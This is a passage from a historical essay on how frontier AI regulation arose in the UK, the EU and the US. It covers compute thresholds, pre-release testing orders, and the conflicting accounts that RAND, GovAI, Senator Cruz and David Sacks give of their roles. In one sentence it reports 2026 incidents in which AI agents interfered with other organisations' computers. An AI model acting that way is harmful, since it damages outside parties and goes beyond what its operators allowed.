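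Earlier access to government had achieved less. Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office in 2022. His advice may have had some effect on officials, but it had not changed the policy by March 2023, when the government published a white paper that declined to regulate the models themselves.

The taskforce changed direction too. When it was announced in April, its main purpose was to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe and reliable models. It turned towards safety only under Hogarth, so the April announcement does not show that the government already wanted a testing body. Without that change, Britain might have spent the same £100 million mostly on industrial policy.

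Some politicians came to want legislation for other reasons. Seger summarises the August report in which a Commons committee asked for an AI bill. The MPs feared that rules made in Brussels and Washington would become the international default if Britain waited. Their twelve challenges for AI governance included bias, privacy, copyright and jobs, with the danger to human life listed last. If Sunak had accepted their argument, Britain might have had a law with no special concern for frontier models. But he said before the summit that Britain would "not rush to regulate".

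### General-purpose AI in the European Union

European governments were arguing about general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for, such as hiring or policing. Systems with many possible uses did not fit neatly into that scheme. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the member governments' negotiations, added an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to say that the law would not cover them automatically. France proposed imposing duties in May 2022. The governments agreed a version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it.

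The problem would have arisen without the Oxford network, because it came from the Commission's design of the law. People outside the Commission may have helped with the solution. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) wrote that AI safety advocates had pushed for the Act to include general-purpose AI, but he did not name them or say when they began. Some of them could belong to the wider Oxford network, so the European rules are not clear evidence of what happens without it.

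The compute threshold came much later. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted to require providers of general-purpose systems to give information to companies that built on them, but to exempt open-source systems. According to Ritchie and colleagues, next came a separate category for models that might pose "systemic risk", which negotiators first defined as models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold.

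Ritchie and colleagues do not say who proposed the figure, and no public source found so far identifies the person. It could have come from the Commission, a member government or an outside adviser. The negotiators reached agreement less than six weeks after Biden signed his order, so they could have taken the idea of a compute threshold from Washington and chosen a lower number. The European case is therefore fairly good evidence that, without GovAI, legislators would still have tried to regulate general-purpose models, but poor evidence that they would have thought of a compute threshold.

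### The 2026 order on pre-release testing

These ideas returned under Donald Trump's second administration, even though he had revoked Biden's order and his adviser David Sacks had questioned Anthropic's motives. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about the model, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

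By early May, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, went further and compared the plan to FDA drug review (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026). Bennet and Marcus had made the same comparison in 2022 and 2023.

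More than 60 of Trump's populist supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, added to the pressure with a letter asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The organiser Amy Kremer told Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026, *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount*) that the leaders of AI companies could not be counted on to protect Americans. Her complaint is closer to what senators had said about social media than to anything in *Superintelligence*.

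Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied him. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version of the order, which gave the government up to 30 days to test a model instead of 90. Participation was voluntary, and the order said nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

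This looks like good evidence that a frightening model leads to proposals for testing even under a government that had rejected them. Freifeld and colleagues' source credited the May draft to four White House officials, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, with input from AI companies. None of the four is known for ties to GovAI. However, the White House cyber office had also been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said this work had begun before Mythos, so at least some interest in testing did not depend on the shock.

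The reply is that officials in 2026 could draw on three years of arguments about licences and pre-release tests, and the clause ruling out licensing suggests that the drafters knew those arguments. The Commerce Department also already had a testing centre, to which several companies were voluntarily giving their models. The centre was the renamed successor to the American AI Safety Institute of 2023, and it has since changed its name again. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

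People close to the network also helped interpret the shock. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for wide release and told the public why. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a poll in May in which 79 per cent of Republican voters supported government testing before release.

The ideas were just as available in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and favoured light regulation, but his administration did not propose vetting models before release. So the ideas were not enough by themselves, and Mythos probably made the difference. Neither 2023 nor 2026 shows how a government would respond to a similar shock if nobody had already proposed what to do, so the 2026 order is better evidence that a shock was needed than that a shock alone would have been enough.

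### Whether, when and in what form

Governments would very likely have taken some action on advanced AI without FHI and GovAI. The European Union was already writing a law, several senators wanted a technology regulator, and Matheny was asking for reports on large training runs. Licensing would almost certainly have come up in the Senate. It is less certain that Britain would have created a safety institute. That depended on Hogarth's appointment and Sunak's wish for an international role, though neither seems to have depended on GovAI.

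The effect on timing is less certain. Leicht argued that ChatGPT opened a "policy window" which existing safety groups worked hard to use. He doubted they had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely, partly because smaller disasters would probably have alerted governments anyway. Events in 2026 gave his argument some support. In several incidents that summer, AI agents interfered with other organisations' computers. Afterwards Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's AI task force, said the task force was considering mandatory reporting by developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He mainly had incident reports in mind, whereas Biden had required reports on training and tests before anything went wrong.

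If Washington would otherwise have waited for such incidents, the people who prepared the 2023 rule brought some form of reporting forward by about three years. But most of the credit would go to the wider network and the security experts. If only FHI and GovAI had been absent, Matheny's April proposal would still have existed, and the order might have come out in the same month.

Oxford-linked researchers probably made the most difference to the form of the agenda. They were early in using training compute to decide which models needed oversight, and the July paper or a text sharing its wording very probably shaped the order's list of dangers. Without them, the order might still have used a compute threshold, because Matheny had proposed one. However, nobody has shown whether he had read Heim and Anderljung's earlier submission.

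The 2026 order gives some idea of what other drafters might have chosen. Its drafters kept the word "frontier" and the idea of testing before release, but defined the models by what they could do. The order told security agencies to develop a secret test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to use the results to decide which models the order covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's published criteria.

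That choice may have had little to do with who was advising officials. One particular ability of Mythos had alarmed them, so testing for it was an obvious way to find similar models. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so the framework could still include a compute figure.

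In 2023 there were other ways to decide which models to regulate, such as Marcus's test of how many people would use a product or Google's focus on high-risk uses. If the White House had adopted one of these, it might still have asked for test results in October 2023, but from a different set of companies.

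## Who tells the origin stories and what they gain

Most public accounts of how the 2023 agenda began come from people who stand to gain from a particular answer. A think tank may want donors to believe its work changed policy, but want a hostile senator to believe it only answered officials' questions. Opponents of the rules gain if voters think a rich and secretive network wrote them.

### Research groups and their funders

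GovAI claimed influence over policy in an annual report that also discussed its need for money. It said it relied on a few large funders, above all Open Philanthropy, and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that it was "better placed than any other non-profit" to carry out its mission. GovAI credited Lennart Heim with shaping policy in two countries and called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training programmes, so its claims about his influence also helped promote those programmes.

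Garfinkel's modest-sounding remark that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply" also explained why GovAI needed money to write more of them. The remark slightly weakens the Oxford case, which depends on the researchers having had proposals ready when governments asked.

Funders also describe their work differently to different audiences. Open Philanthropy explained a $2.5 million gift to RAND by saying that RAND was well placed to use the money "to great impact". When David Sacks accused the foundation of paying for propaganda, a spokesperson said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks of AI. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither alone gives a good idea of how much influence the foundation wanted.

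### RAND's descriptions of its own role

RAND has good reasons to claim influence. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Jason Matheny said that people who left academia for RAND wanted to "affect some consequential policy". RAND's *Center on AI, Security, and Technology* invites gifts on a web page where it says that donors support much of its research. But RAND also needs governments of both parties to trust it. On its page about itself, RAND claims to have "informed countless policies" and to be free from political and commercial pressure.

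RAND has described its part in Biden's order in at least three ways:

| When | Audience | Description |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | RAND's staff | Its analysis had "informed" an executive action expected the next week |
| December 2023 | The press, after Politico's story | Its staff had a role in drafting, which a spokesperson described as initial recommendations for some provisions |
| 2025 | Fox News | Matheny had "no role", but researchers supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked |

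The latest version comes from Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order and RAND was hoping to work with his administration, so credit for the order had become something of a liability. RAND's spokesperson told Fox that much of its analysis concerned parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, and that Matheny wanted to help the administration shape its policies.

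The three descriptions don't flatly contradict each other. "Informed" can mean anything from supplying a clause to sending a report that an official opened. Matheny may also have had no personal part in crafting the order while his staff sent in drafts. But he had asked senators for a similar reporting rule in April 2023, and he could have influenced the order through that proposal even if he had no part in crafting it.

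The descriptions differ on who took the initiative. "Initial recommendations" suggests that RAND proposed some provisions first, whereas "in response to requests from policymakers" suggests that officials approached RAND. Both could be true if an official asked for ideas and RAND's staff then suggested a reporting rule. In that case, RAND would deserve a good deal of credit for the rule, even though an official had asked first.

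### Company leaders and politicians

Company leaders who say they asked for regulation appear responsible and can expect governments to consult them about the details. Sam Altman seems to have partly recognized this in 2015, when he suggested holding back his letter on regulation until he had a laboratory. By 2025, he had less reason to remind senators that he had once asked for a licensing agency.

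Critics of the companies also benefit from repeating that the companies asked for rules, because it supports the charge that the companies wanted to shut out competitors. Since the story helps both sides, neither has much reason to mention that Lindsey Graham was already proposing licences for social media companies in 2022.

Senators generally want voters to think they consulted experts but made up their own minds. Richard Blumenthal's office told Politico that he made independent decisions, but it also publicised his statement that executives and experts would help shape legislation. Neither statement identifies who wrote the licensing clause, and a senator who wants credit for a bill has little reason to name the person who did.

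Former officials can be more generous with credit. Alondra Nelson, who was acting director of the White House science office under Biden, discussed Trump's new testing order in KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026). She said that "industry leaders, academic researchers have told us" about the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. She also had something to gain, because the remark made Biden's officials look far-sighted just as Trump's were changing course. Her account supports the view that both researchers and companies reached the government, but she gave no names or dates.

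### Senator Cruz's letters

In 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to several agencies and organisations about AI policy. He blamed different people at different times.

In July 2024, Senator Cruz wrote to four federal agencies to ask whether outside organisations might be paying some of their staff. The Senate Commerce Committee announced the letters in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The White House had reported that agencies had finished the work that Biden's executive order on AI required of them by April, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz inferred that they had borrowed staff from elsewhere. In one of the letters, dated 1 July, he wrote that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

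The staff he was asking about had come to help carry out the order. Unless some of them had also worked on its text before October 2023, they could not have caused it, so even a full list of their employers would be little help in explaining its origin.

The letter that Cruz, of the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny on 13 September was more relevant but less careful. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND assisted in drafting the order. But Matheny was speaking at an internal meeting, and the Washington Examiner quotes him as saying that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Cruz described section 4 of the order as a plan to control speech, but the section's reporting duty covers matters such as training,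 security and test results.

The letter, sent less than eight weeks before the presidential election, also served a political purpose. Cruz connected RAND with what he called the administration's censorship of social media, and mentioned donors to Kamala Harris's campaign. But he also made some useful requests. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order before its publication. A full answer would help historians more than almost anything now public.

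By November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz was blaming European organisations for influencing American AI policy. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires some foreign-linked groups to disclose their political work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). His example was GovAI, and he cited its lobbying, its comments on American policy and a San Francisco conference it had co-hosted with Britain's AI Safety Institute. GovAI had itself listed comments to the Commerce Department and meetings in Washington among its achievements for 2023.

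Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) described the request as being about undue influence by European governments, which made GovAI's part sound even larger. GovAI was British, but its largest funder was an American foundation. Even if GovAI should have registered, that would show that it tried to influence American policy, not that it succeeded.

The story of hidden influence also appeared outside Republican circles. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND. Its account and the Republican one came from different political positions, but both relied on Politico for RAND's links and its part in the order, so they should count as one source on those points.

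Fox reported some evidence that did not come from Politico. In a 2017 speech, Matheny encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs and said that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". The speech is good evidence that he wanted people who shared his aims to enter government, and that he was fairly open about it. It does not show what any of them did there six years later.

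### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks made the broader accusation that donors linked to effective altruism had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology. She documented hundreds of groups that favoured strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, the donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI could destroy humanity, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source.

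If the count is right, a few people paid for much of the field. But the total includes the cost of studying the risk, so it does not measure spending on public persuasion, let alone on the 2023 proposals. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down", though her map of the network also includes university laboratories and blogs, which share some language but may not coordinate.

Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the gap on "propaganda money". China and the United States also differ in their news media, their economies and their experience of new technology, any of which could affect the answers. A more useful test would have been whether American opinion changed as the donors spent more.

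Open Philanthropy answered that technology had greatly improved people's lives, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI also carried unprecedented risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism and had his own reason to defend the movement, replied more directly. He told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talked about. If the donors had created the public's fears, those fears would probably match their own more closely. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" in May 2023 was job losses, which fits Adelstein's argument, though Roytburg quotes no poll that supports it.

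Both men were mainly discussing public opinion, but officials wrote the 2023 order. A small network can advise officials without persuading the public. So Adelstein could be right about public opinion even if RAND had a large influence on the reporting rule.

Sacks had political and financial reasons to prefer his version, since he opposed regulating AI and came from a venture capital firm. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, he could dismiss the people asking for regulation without answering their arguments. His version became harder to maintain in May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was about to turn towards oversight because of national-security concerns. By then Sacks had left his post, and he was among those who lobbied Trump not to sign the order, according to Kahn.

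### How a self-serving account can be true

People who gain from a claim might make it even if it were false, so it needs to be checked against independent evidence. RAND wanted to impress its staff and Cruz wanted to embarrass Biden, but neither motive is evidence that RAND's work had little or no effect on the executive order.

People with a stake in the story also tend to leave out facts rather than invent them. RAND could tell its staff about its influence and tell Fox that officials had asked for its help without lying to either. A historian therefore has to ask what each speaker left out, and can use a few rules to decide which statements to trust most.

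One rule is to prefer records that people made before they knew the outcome. When Matheny testified to a House committee on 22 June 2023, there was no order for RAND to take credit for or disown, so his written testimony is better evidence of what he wanted than anything RAND said later. He also made his October remark to staff before Biden signed the order, but by then he expected it within days, so on this count the remark is weaker evidence than the testimony.

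Historians also give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. In 2025, RAND's spokesperson conceded to Fox News that its researchers had contributed to an order that Trump had revoked, even though denying any involvement would have been convenient. That concession deserves more belief than the denial about Matheny, which suited RAND.

A claim is also stronger if a rival with its own evidence confirms it. The Washington Examiner criticized Ben Buchanan's route from a think tank to the White House, but the documents it obtained about his pay support his account that he was an academic on loan to the government. The documents cannot confirm his claim about whom he answered to there.
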